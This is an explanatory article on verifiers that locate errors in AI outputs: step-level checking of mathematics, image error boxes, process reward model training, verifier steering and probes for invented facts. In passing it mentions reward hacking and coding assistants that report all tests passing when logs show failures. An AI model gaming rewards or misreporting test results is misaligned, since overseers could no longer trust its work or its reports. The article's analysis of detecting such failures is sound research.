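# How AI verifiers locate errors in generated outputs, and how that is used to control generative models

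## What an error-locating verifier does

A generative model produces output such as an essay, a program or a picture on request, and that output is often only partly right. A verifier is a second model, or an ordinary computer program, that checks the output of the first model, called the generator, against the request or known facts. The simplest verifiers return a right-or-wrong verdict or a single score. An error-locating verifier also identifies the location of the error, such as the number of a reasoning step, a phrase in a report or a rectangle on an image.

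Error-locating verification originated in work on mathematics and image generation. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) distinguishes outcome verification, which checks only the final answer, from process verification, which checks each reasoning step. Images have no reasoning steps, so image verifiers identify the regions that contain errors.

### A sum and a picture

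Take a word problem. A shop has 80 jars, sells 15% of them and packs the rest in boxes of four, which it sells for $5 each. How much do the boxes bring in? A language model writes:

1. 15% is 0.15.
2. The shop sells 0.15 × 80 = 12 jars.
3. That leaves 80 − 12 = 72 jars.
4. 72 jars fill 72 ÷ 4 = 18 boxes.
5. 18 boxes at $5 each bring in $90.

The subtraction in step 3 should give 68, so the right answer is 17 boxes and $85. Steps 4 and 5 are calculated correctly, but from the incorrect 72 in step 3.

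Suppose a generator makes a subtraction error in step 3 of a five-step solution. If the verifier returns only "incorrect", the generator can try again, but with no indication of which step is wrong, it may rewrite a sound step or repeat the same error. If the verifier returns "step 3", the generator can keep steps 1 and 2, redo the subtraction and recompute steps 4 and 5. The verifier then checks the new version, and the process repeats until the verifier finds no error or the number of rounds reaches a preset limit.

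The annotation guidelines in *Where, What, Why, and Importance* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) include an image with three cats, generated from a prompt for two cats on a red sofa. If a verifier only labels the image "false", the generator can only draw a new one, which may have two cats but a green sofa. A verifier that draws a box around one cat and adds an instruction to delete it lets an image editor remove that cat without changing the sofa.

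A verdict without further detail can be of little use to a model revising its output. In *CriticGEC* (Chang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model corrected faulty Chinese sentences, a trained critic reviewed each attempt, and the model could revise once. The results were scored with F0.5, which combines precision (the share of the model's edits that were right) and recall (the share of the needed edits it made), giving precision more weight. Without a critic, the model scored 19.03. When the critic could only accept an attempt or reply "Incorrect; please try again", the score fell to 18.50, because precision dropped from 22.73 to 20.05 while recall rose only from 11.53 to 14.12. With the critic's full comments, the score reached 46.44. Those comments also explained each error and suggested a correction, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to locating the errors.

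Verdicts alone are useful for choosing among several outputs, since this doesn't require knowing where the rejected ones went wrong. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier called Arbiter to judge programs written for programming contests. On one benchmark, a program picked at random from a model's outputs was correct about 66% of the time. Using Arbiter's verdicts to pick one of eight programs, with one check per program, raised that to 76.8%.

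### Verdict, location and explanation

Verifiers often return several outputs at once, and it is easy to attribute the effect of one to another. In the cat example, the verdict is "false", the location is the box, and the explanation is "There are three cats and the prompt requests two". Many systems add a repair instruction, here "delete this cat". *SAFE* (2026), which checks reasoning against source passages while the generator is still writing, returns a label for each step, a diagnosis, and guidance for correcting it.

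*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) lists the ways a verifier of step-by-step mathematics can fail. It may accept a solution that contains an error (a false acceptance), reject a step in an entirely correct solution (a false rejection, one kind of false alarm), or correctly reject a solution but point to the wrong step. On the jar problem, "incorrect, step 2" would be right about the solution but would make the generator redo a correct multiplication.

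Locating errors also takes extra computing. *Reading Decisions Before Spans* (Gong and Chen, 2026) studies a small verifier that checks coding assistants' reports against the evidence, for instance a report that all tests passed when the log records two failures. The verifier normally lists the unsupported quotations, but as soon as it starts a non-empty list, that can serve as an alarm. On 2,015 reports, stopping at the alarm took 68 seconds of computing, compared with 446 for the full list, at practically the same accuracy. In a separate timing, stopping after the first quotation took 205 seconds, compared with 426 for the full list. The alarm is the better choice for someone who only wants to know which reports to read, but it doesn't help with fixing them.

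Explanations usually, but not always, locate the error. Deng and colleagues had three competitive programmers audit 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses. Of the 163 that correctly identified a real bug, 82.2% located its cause and 54.0% suggested a fix. Arbiter can also write a small program that produces an input on which the faulty code fails. This counterexample is strong evidence for the verdict, but it doesn't show where in the code the error is. Deng and colleagues also had two language models revise faulty programs over eight rounds, at three levels of difficulty. In five of the six comparisons, the models did better when given the verdict and a written diagnosis than when given the verdict and a counterexample. On the hardest problems the stronger model's best attempts averaged 39.1 points with the diagnosis and 35.8 with the counterexample.

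A generator can also get the location of an error without the reasons. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which models checked their own solutions, located the error, and corrected it with or without the written reasoning from the check. Averaged over eight models, correction brought a gain of 3.3% without the reasoning and 5.3% with it. Including the reasoning raised the largest model's gain from 11.1% to 22.0%, but a small model went from a gain of 2.4% to a loss of 2.2%. An explanation therefore seems to help a generator that can use it, but may confuse one that can't.

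### The forms a location takes

A **step number** is the most compact form. The verifier usually returns the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. Some schemes count from zero, so the third step is number 2. The number doesn't identify which figure in the step is wrong, or any separate mistakes in later steps. Schemes also differ on whether a step counts as wrong when it only carries forward an earlier error. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) includes a prompt for a step checker, with a worked example that computes 15% of 80 as 120. The example marks both the bad multiplication and the final line that repeats 120 as invalid. By that rule, steps 3, 4 and 5 of the jar problem are all wrong, while first-error localisation returns only step 3.

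Even the earliest wrong step can be hard to identify. If step 3 had given 70, step 4 would give 17.5 boxes, and a checker reading from the top might flag step 4, although its division is correct. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the step that introduces an error from the step where it becomes visible.

A **text span** is a stretch of words, and it can isolate a single false phrase in an otherwise sound paragraph. Verifiers that write text often give the span as a quotation, which a program then has to find in the original. If the verifier misquotes the original, its alarm has no valid location. This happened with 14 of 875 alarms when Gong and Chen stopped their verifier after its first quotation. Spans also handle omissions badly, since a missing warning, for example, has no words to mark.

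On images, a **point** is quick to place but has no size. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to click on flaws, treated each click as a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height, and averaged the discs of three annotators into a **heatmap**, a grid of values that are higher where more people saw a fault. Heatmaps suit smears and odd textures that have no clear edge. But with this method the preset radius sets the size of the mark, whatever the size of the flaw, and two neighbouring faults can merge into one patch, so each can't be given its own reason. *ImageDoctor* (2025) pairs its heatmaps with written reasoning about the image, but does not tie each reason to its own patch.

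A **box** marks a definite area, and a verifier can attach a type, a reason and a severity to each one. A box also includes background that contains no error. The common measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width scores 0.5.

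People often disagree about where a fault is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had new annotators mark their test images again, and counted two boxes as matching if their intersection over union (IoU) was at least 0.5. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement with the original annotators was 0.278 for visual defects such as fused fingers and 0.409 for mismatches with the prompt. A verifier's score against human boxes is hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for human agreement.

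Some errors have no single correct location. If a prompt asks for two cats and the image shows three, deleting any one of them would satisfy the prompt. But if the reference answer has a box around the left-hand cat, a verifier that marks the right-hand one scores zero. A missing object is also hard to locate, because it has no pixels to mark. Liang and colleagues partly addressed this by also having annotators mark the words of the prompt that the image misrepresents or leaves out.

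### The models and training methods involved

A *diffusion image generator* starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over many small steps. A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can serve as an image verifier because a box around an error is four numbers, which it can write as text. Some newer models both generate and edit images, so one model can draw the cats and then, when instructed, add, delete or modify something in a marked region of its own picture.

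A *reward model* scores outputs and is usually trained on people's ratings or choices. Most reward models give a single score for the whole output. *Reinforcement learning* uses such scores to adjust a generator so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The generator may learn to get higher scores without producing better outputs, which is called reward hacking. Researchers therefore use *checkable rewards*, which come from a rule or a program, where possible. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes three: an exact match with the known answer, a mathematics checker that recognises equivalent expressions, and running generated code on test cases. It uses a language model as judge for questions without such a test. IoU is also checkable when there is a reference box, and *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a verifier.

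*GRPO*, short for group relative policy optimisation, is a common way to train a model on rewards. It samples several outputs for the same prompt and scores each one, then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Say the generator writes eight answers to the jar problem and two are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right answer gets +1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

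In the plain version, every word of an answer gets that same number. Steps 1 and 2 of the faulty solution get the same −0.58 as the bad subtraction, even though they are correct. If all eight answers fail, each gets zero, and the verdicts provide no direction for improvement. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an output deserve the reward or the penalty.

### Two uses and two questions

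Once a verifier has located an error, the location can be used to repair the output or to train the generator. *STRIDE* (2026) uses a verifier's comments on each step to identify the "first point of failure", the earliest step with a fault, and the generator starts again from there. For an image, an editor redraws the marked region. In training, the penalty is applied to the error, such as a wrong subtraction or an extra cat, and not to the rest of the output. Repair doesn't change the generator, so it may make the same error again. Training is meant to correct the generator itself, but it costs much more.

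In this line of work, "control" means getting an output to match what someone asked for. For example, a controllable image generator draws two cats when asked for two. AI-safety researchers also use the word for measures that stop an untrustworthy model from doing damage, which is a different problem.

How much locating errors contributes to control depends on two questions.

It is hard to tell whether locating errors helps beyond improving the verdict, because training a verifier to locate errors can also make its verdicts more accurate, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues found with boxes. A generator trained or guided by such a verifier may improve because the verifier catches more errors. A test that isolated the effect of location would hold the verdict fixed and vary only whether the generator is told where the error is. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) comes fairly close. In tests with two small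 language models on mathematics and science questions, feedback tied to a specific part of the answer generally worked better than ordinary feedback in a follow-up message. Correcting the answer in place and having the model continue from there worked better still, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from removing the mistake from the model's context.

A verifier learns from the mistakes in its training data, so it may not help generators that make different ones. The critic that Chang and colleagues built improved every model they paired it with, but all of those models belonged to the Qwen family, as did the models whose attempts it had trained on. Liang and colleagues trained their verifier on images from variants of Stable Diffusion and used it to improve Muse, a generator that had supplied none of those images. Muse is only one model, though. If a verifier had mostly seen badly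 drawn hands, a generator that draws hands well but garbles the text on signs would be a harder test.

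## Finding the first wrong step in written reasoning

Much of the research on first-error localisation uses a benchmark that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ProcessBench*. They count four kinds of fault as errors: wrong mathematics, invalid logic, misapplied concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that affect whether the solution holds. Annotators could also use their own expert judgement to mark a step as wrong.

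### Why only the first error counts

Annotators may disagree about steps that follow correctly from an earlier mistake, such as steps 4 and 5 of the jar problem. Zheng and colleagues avoid this disagreement by scoring only the first error.

Even then, the location of the first error depends on the labeling convention. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier on labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. These labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true, while ProcessBench marks such a step only if the gap affects the solution's validity. A verifier trained on the stricter labels should flag some steps too early by ProcessBench's standard. Over three training checkpoints, the number of flags before the reference step rose from 158 to 236 to 379. This increase fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the training data also changed after the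 first checkpoint and no one had audited the early flags.

### How a verifier arrives at a step number

A process reward model is usually a language model with a small classifier in place of the part that predicts the next word. The classifier takes the model's internal state at the end of each step and labels the step "right" or "wrong". The first step labeled "wrong" is taken as the location of the error. Some models instead give each step a score, and a step counts as wrong if its score is below a chosen threshold. Suppose such a model gives the five steps of the jar problem scores of 0.97, 0.96, 0.31, 0.58 and 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, the first wrong step is step 3, but with a threshold of 0.3, every step passes and the answer is −1.

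The choice of threshold can therefore change a model's results considerably. Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the easiest part of their benchmark and applied it to the rest. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for scientific and logical reasoning, instead sets a separate threshold for each subject, using 40 labelled solutions.

A generative verifier finds the first wrong step by writing a critique, so it needs no classifier. Zheng and colleagues gave ordinary language models the problem and the numbered steps, and asked them to criticise the solution step by step and end with the number of the first wrong step. For open models, they sampled eight critiques and took the most common answer. Writing critiques takes more computation than running a process reward model, which reads the solution once, but the verifier can redo a calculation before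 judging it, and the critique explains its judgement.

### Three sources of step labels

Process reward models learn from solutions with labelled steps. The labels can come from people, sampled continuations or errors that researchers insert, and each source has its own bias.

For the PRM800K dataset, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people labelled steps as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and a positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. All other steps were negative, including correct leaps that were hard to check, so the labels partly measure clarity. Labellers saw the final answer but no worked solution. Seeing one might have biased them towards a single route.

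At first, labellers extended solutions one step at a time, and many solutions stalled on reasonable remarks that made no progress. In the second phase, they received complete solutions and stopped at the first step they rated negative, which left the later steps unlabelled. A process reward model trained on this data has few examples of what happens after an error, including cases where the solution recovers.

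*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addressed this gap with a model that predicts the probability that each step breaks valid reasoning and the probability that it repairs invalid reasoning. If the reasoning is valid with probability 0.95 before a step, and the step has a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0.1, the probability that the reasoning is valid after the step is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.195. Because these probabilities link every step to the last one, an easily obtained label for the final answer can also help train the model to judge earlier steps. On ProcessBench the model scored 65.8 out of 100, compared with 58.3 when trained on step labels alone and 56.2 when trained on final-answer labels alone. Setting the repair probability to zero lowered the score by only 1.3 points, so most of the gain came from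 combining the two kinds of label.

**Sampled continuations.** Math-Shepherd, an early process reward model, replaced human labellers with a second language model, called a completer. The completer receives the solution up to a given step and finishes it several times. If its answers are often right, the step is probably sound. The step's "soft" label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and its "hard" label is 1 if at least one does, otherwise 0.

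Checking every step this way takes a lot of work, but *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) cites earlier evidence that training can work with only the location of the first error. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses binary search to find that location. The search tests the solution at its midpoint, keeps the half that contains the error, and repeats. A 16-step solution needs about four tests instead of 16.

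The label can be wrong because it depends on what the completer does next. If two of eight continuations from the bad subtraction in the jar solution correct the mistake and reach $85, the wrong step gets a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of 1, the same hard label as a correct step. A correct step can also get a low label because the completer fails later. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels with human marks and found them accurate only 61% to 67% of the time, depending on which model generated the steps. They then used a language model to find continuations that explicitly corrected the step being labeled, and stopped counting those as successes. With this filter, the ProcessBench score of a model trained on the labels rose from 30.4 to 44.3. It rose to 57.4 when the model also revised labels that strongly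 conflicted with its own predictions, over several rounds of training.

Such a filter can't detect a correction that never appears in the text. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models on grade-school problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the reasoning still ended in a wrong conclusion but the final answer was right. The models explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases.

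**Injected errors.** Researchers who insert an error themselves know where it is. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) start from a chain of logical deductions verified by a symbolic prover. They corrupt one step, for example by applying a rule in the wrong direction, and recompute every later step from the corrupted result so the rest of the chain stays coherent. For most error types, the prover then checks that the corrupted conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. Finally, they translate the chain into ordinary language.

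The location of each error is certain, but the errors come from templates and may not resemble the mistakes language models make. Training on 20,000 of these examples raised a small Llama model's ProcessBench score from 4.1 to 19.2. The gain shows some transfer from logic to mathematics, but the score is still very poor.

*LeanPRM* avoids both human labels and injected errors by translating each step into Lean, but the translation introduces its own bias. In one of its examples, the mathematics in a step is sound, but the step gets a "wrong" label because the Lean version uses a form of a theorem's name that the software library doesn't accept.

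*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares training on human labels, sampled continuations and labels from a language model acting as judge. On ProcessBench, human labels gave the best results despite being the smallest dataset, while sampled continuations gave the worst despite being the largest. The human labels covered only problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, but the model trained on them also did better on harder olympiad problems. Sampled continuations worked well only on the easy problems, probably because a right answer is weaker evidence of right reasoning when the problem is hard. Zheng and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of solutions to grade-school problems with right final answers, but in 51.8% of such solutions to their hardest problems.

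### ProcessBench and its scores

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and the harder MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH collections. Twelve models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Some split their text into fragments and others into long blocks, so another model divided the solutions again into steps of more even size. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics then marked the first error, using a reference solution.

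Three annotators reviewed each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues brought in one or two more until three gave the same answer, and they discarded about 30% of the solutions overall. Even among the solutions they kept, the first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 95.9% of the correct GSM8K ones. The benchmark therefore leaves out many cases in which experts could not agree on where the first error was.

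The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), of two accuracies: the share of faulty solutions for which the verifier identifies exactly the marked step, and the share of fully correct solutions for which it returns −1. A verifier with 0.6 on faulty solutions and 0.9 on correct ones gets 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.72, slightly below the ordinary average of 0.75. The gap is much larger when the two accuracies are far apart. On GSM8K, a small Qwen mathematics model accepted every correct solution but located only 15.5% of the errors, so its F1 was 26.8 out of 100, compared with an ordinary average of about 58.

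The first results are now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI's o1-mini scored highest at 87.9, ahead of the open model QwQ-32B-Preview at 71.5 and GPT-4o at 61.9. A process reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 56.5, and Math-Shepherd scored 31.5.

Sun and colleagues tested newer models on both ProcessBench and LSR-Ben, which contains 3,595 solutions from nine fields, including physics, biology and deductive logic. LSR-Ben solutions average 13.7 steps, compared with 7.1 in ProcessBench. The language models in this table had their "thinking" mode on, which lets them reason at length before answering.

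| Verifier | Type | ProcessBench F1 | LSR-Ben average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | language model | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | language model | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026 version) | language model | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | process reward model | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | process reward model | 77.8 | 28.7 |
| VersaPRM | process reward model, not limited to mathematics | 51.5 | 34.1 |

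None of these reaches o1-mini's older score on ProcessBench. The difference probably doesn't mean that newer models are worse at mathematics, because the two groups ran their tests separately and ProcessBench's rules penalize a verifier that flags small gaps in justification. GPT-5.5 does tend to flag steps early. With thinking off, it flagged a step before the marked error in 41.7% of the faulty LSR-Ben solutions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of ProcessBench's labels may be wrong, so a score of 100 may not be a sensible target.

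The drop in scores outside mathematics is harder to explain away, especially for process reward models. On LSR-Ben, the best process reward model's score fell by about half, while the best language model's fell by about a quarter. Sun and colleagues also compared the four best models of each type on faulty solutions, with thinking off. On average, the process reward models missed the first error in 52.7% of cases and flagged an earlier, correct step in 22.7%. For the language models, the figures were 26.6% and 28.6%. The process reward models most often missed errors of outside knowledge, such as a false fact about biology, perhaps because most of them had been trained only on mathematics. The language models most often missed calculation errors.

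### Judging steps and finding the first error

A verifier can be good at judging individual steps and still be unreliable at finding the first wrong one. Chi and Wang tested five language models on 100 of their synthetic solutions, each with seven to ten steps. The best model, Gemini-3.1, had an accuracy of 0.941 at judging single steps but 0.825 at identifying the first unsupported step. GPT-5 scored 0.866 and 0.575 on the same two tasks.

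Chi and Wang conclude that first-error localisation is more than ordinary step classification. However, some of the gap between accuracy on single steps and accuracy on first errors is simple arithmetic. To name step 3 as the first error, a verifier has to accept steps 1 and 2 and then reject step 3. If each judgement were right with probability 0.941, independently of the others, all three would be right with probability 0.83. The result could therefore come from a verifier that has no special difficulty with first errors but could make a mistake at any of several steps. Either way, accuracy on single steps overstates how often the verifier will give a generator the right place to restart.

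Seeing the correct solution may help a verifier find the first error less than one might expect. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested six models with and without a reference solution on 1,002 faulty student solutions to grade-school problems and 2,077 faulty solutions from PRM800K. The reference solution raised the share of first errors that GPT-4o located from 54.5% to 63.6% on the student solutions and from 39.3% to 43.7% on PRM800K.

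A reference solution often takes a different approach from the student's, so the steps don't match. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model first rewrite the reference to follow the student's approach, changing only what was necessary. With the rewritten reference, GPT-4o reached 64.6% on the student solutions and 49.4% on PRM800K. Llama3.1-405B gained more on PRM800K, rising from 24.1% without help to 47.9% with it.

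By contrast, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics fell from 45.0% accuracy on the student solutions without help to 19.1% with its own rewritten solution, barely above the 18.3% for random guessing. It often copied the student's first error into the "corrected" version and then forced the later steps to produce the known answer, even on a problem it could solve by itself. Across all the models, solving a problem was only weakly related to finding the error in someone else's attempt. These models are now old. Every solution in the test was also faulty, so the test couldn't measure how often a reference solution would prevent false alarms.

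The models' mistakes in locating errors also varied with the type of error. They tended to place misunderstandings of the question much later than they occurred, and missing or superfluous quantities slightly too early. When they misplaced calculation errors, they did not tend to place them either too early or too late.

### Where an error starts and where it shows

An error may become apparent well after the step that caused it, for instance when a misread question leads to several sensible-looking steps. Wang and colleagues designed Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO) for this problem. The method gives an existing language model a series of prompts and needs no training.

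PRO makes two checks on each step. The incoming check tests whether the step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and the outgoing check tests whether it is a valid basis for the next one. In the version of the jar problem where step 3 gives 70 jars, the incoming check might miss the bad subtraction, but step 3 can still fail the outgoing check because step 4 then produces 17.5 boxes.

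When a step passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one, PRO splits that step and the next into smaller pieces and checks them again. This removes mismatches that arise only because a step combines several operations. The error becomes visible at the first step that fails the incoming check or still has a mismatch after the recheck.

To find the source of the error, PRO then has the language model list up to five suspect steps from anywhere in the solution, always including the step where the error became visible. PRO rewrites each suspect step using only the problem and the steps before it, then repeats the two checks to see whether the inconsistency goes away. Finally, the model picks the most likely origin based on the order of the suspect steps and the results of the rewrites.

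Wang and colleagues prove two theorems about these checks. Let τ<sub>seq</sub> be the first step that fails the incoming check, and let τ* be the first step that fails either check. Each is infinite if there is no such step.

- **Theorem 1:** τ* is never later than τ<sub>seq</sub>, and can be earlier. Every step that fails the incoming check also belongs to the larger set of steps that fail at least one check, so the larger set can't start later. If all incoming checks pass but an outgoing check fails at step j, then τ<sub>seq</sub> is infinite and τ* is at most j.
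- **Theorem 2:** No rule that uses only incoming checks can always find τ*. Take two solutions in which every incoming check passes. In one, the outgoing check fails at step 1, so τ* = 1. In the other, no check fails, so τ* is infinite. The incoming results are identical, so the rule must give the same answer for both and is wrong about one.

Both results follow almost directly from the definitions, and they concern where an inconsistency becomes visible rather than where it began. An earlier detection can also be less accurate. In the original jar solution, a perfect incoming check would flag step 3. But the link between steps 2 and 3 is also broken, so the outgoing check can fail at step 2 and put τ* one step too early.

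The search for the source has to undo such mistakes, and it appears to do so. With Qwen2.5-32B on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, PRO scored an F1 of 79.10 with the search and 57.78 without it. Removing the outgoing check and the closer look as well raised the score to 68.64.

The more important comparison is with Graph of Verification, an existing method that only checks forwards. On the same 400 GSM8K solutions, PRO's F1, calculated from the published accuracies, was between 0.2 points lower and 1.1 points higher, depending on the language model. With Qwen2.5-72B, PRO located more errors (76.8% compared with 71.0%) but accepted fewer correct solutions (90.7% compared with 97.4%). PRO's extra checking therefore improves F1 very little, if at all, on short grade-school solutions.

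The gains were larger on medical reasoning. Wang and colleagues used 450 explanations, half with an injected error. PRO raised the share of errors located by between 8 and 15 percentage points, although all four language models also rejected more correct explanations. F1 rose by about 2 to 19 points. In one case about a boy with type 1 diabetes, step 2 contained an unsupported claim about the cause. The next two steps were plausible, and only step 5 was obviously absurd, stating that beta cells produce furosemide, a drug. PRO identified step 2 as the first error, whereas the forward-only method identified step 5.

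An artificial addition task shows the same pattern. At the smallest size, PRO scored 98.4 and the forward-only method scored 99.4. At the largest size, with four times the depth, PRO scored 56.5 and the forward-only method scored 46.6. PRO seems to be worth the extra work when an error can pass through many steps before it shows.

### Verifiers that are too strict or too lenient

A verifier can also make mistakes because it is too lenient or too strict. If a process reward model outputs scores, its strictness can be adjusted by moving the threshold. A generative verifier has no such threshold. It can be prompted to be more critical, but *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* reports that prompts tuned for one benchmark worked poorly on another.

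A verifier may already be leaning towards a verdict on a step before it writes its critique, so the critique may not decide the verdict. Some of Qwen3-8B's errors as a verifier suggested this. In one, a solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the verifier repeated the wrong result and approved it. In another, it rejected a correct calculation of a rectangle's area because of how the solution described the dimensions.

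The researchers looked for this tendency in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They had the verifier check each faulty solution 16 times and kept the solutions where it sometimes located the error and sometimes accepted every step. They recorded the hidden state at the line break just before the verifier discussed the wrong step. They then subtracted the average state before a false acceptance from the average state before a correct rejection to get a direction for "stricter". They used correct solutions in the same way to get a direction for "more lenient".

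Adding a multiple of the strict direction at each line break made the verifier stricter without retraining it. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the best setting cut false acceptances by 33.3%. The lenient direction cut false rejections by up to 56.5%. The critiques also changed. In the example above, the stricter verifier recalculated the expression and gave x + 59.

Applying the same push everywhere raises one accuracy but lowers the other. The full method, VerifySteer, uses a small classifier to estimate whether the solution is correct, then pushes towards strictness if it looks wrong and towards leniency if it looks right. It skips any line break where the hidden state already points in the desired direction. This raised Qwen3-8B's ProcessBench score from 69.9 to 72.3, about the same as a majority vote over four critiques, which takes four times as much computation. On Hard2Verify, a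 benchmark of recent competition problems, it raised a specially trained 20-billion-parameter verifier's score from 41.5 to 51.1. That verifier improved on both faulty and correct solutions, but it still located the error in only 37.3% of the faulty ones.

Phan and colleagues found a similar direction by comparing a model's hidden states when it silently recovered from an injected error with its hidden states when its reasoning had been right throughout. Pushing along that direction raised the share of ProcessBench errors that their models located by about 5%, and pushing against it lowered the share. With the stronger push, some models also rejected more correct solutions.

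## Locating errors in factual text, translations and agents' action logs

A mathematical solution can be divided into numbered steps, so a verifier locating the first error only has to return a step number. Biographies and translations have no such steps, so the verifier has to work out where each error starts and ends. An agent, meaning a language model that takes actions such as searching the web or editing files, leaves a numbered log, but the action that makes the task fail may look sensible in that log.

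### Invented facts

Many fact-checking systems first split a text into claims. For example, a language model rewrites "Ruth Hale, born in Leeds in 2002, won the prize twice" as three claims that make sense on their own: Ruth Hale was born in Leeds, Ruth Hale was born in 2002, and Ruth Hale won the prize twice. The system then searches for evidence on each claim, and a model judges whether the evidence supports it.

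Rewriting makes the claims easier to check but breaks their link to the original words. "Ruth Hale was born in 2002" doesn't appear in the sentence, so if the year is wrong, the system has to trace the failed claim back to "2002". The process is also slow. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) notes that one sentence can produce tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and model calls.

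Obeso and colleagues' method looks for invented names, dates, places and citations, which they call hallucinated entities. To get training data, they had language models write long answers to factual questions. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out the entities in each answer and labelled them as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as invented, and discarded any entity they couldn't confidently match to words in the original answer.

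They used these labels to train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state as the model writes. For each token (a word or part of a word), the probe takes the hidden state h from a layer about 95% of the way through the network and computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w and b are learned, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. This number, p, is the estimated probability that the token belongs to an invented entity. The model computes h anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation and can flag invented entities mid-sentence.

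An invented entity may contain only one wrong token, such as the "02" in "born in 2002". Training therefore starts by using every token and gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token in each entity. By the end, the probe has to give at least one token in an invented entity a high score, and every token in a real one a low score. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the model. The adapters can change what the model writes, but a penalty kept those changes very small while still allowing good detection.

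Obeso and colleagues measured performance with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen invented entity scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the simple probe reached 0.87 and the LoRA version reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 0.71. The probes did equally well on medical questions, which were not in their training data.

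Even so, the alarms would often be wrong. At a threshold where the LoRA probe flagged 10% of real entities, it caught 72% of invented ones. In a text with 900 real entities and 100 invented ones, that would mean 90 false alarms and 72 correct ones. The labels are also imperfect. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of a sample of 50 entities. In a separate test with planted errors, the labelling process found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

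The probes transferred well between generators. Obeso and colleagues trained one on each of five models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, and tested it on text from the others. AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model result. Probes on larger models did better, and text from larger models was harder to check, perhaps because it contained true facts that the smaller models hadn't learned. However, the same process labelled all the text, so a systematic mistake by Claude could affect both training and testing. Checking another model's text also means running it through the probe's model, which takes more compute than reading a state that already exists.

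The method has trouble with false relationships between real things. In "Marie Curie was born in Paris", the person and the city are both real, but she wasn't born there. Claude sometimes labelled a whole phrase in such cases. A system that checks claims has less trouble here, because the claim as a whole is false. Gong and Chen's verifier quotes the unsupported words, so it doesn't have to rewrite the text or rely on entities, but it needs a record to check the words against.

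### Errors in translations

Translation researchers have long asked people to mark errors in the text itself. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator marks each faulty span and gives it a category, such as mistranslation, and a severity. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is simpler: annotators mark spans and their severity without categorizing them, and give an overall score from 0 to 100. WMT (2026), the annual machine translation conference, defines a minor error as an imperfection that leaves the core message intact, and a major error as one that confuses or misrepresents the meaning.

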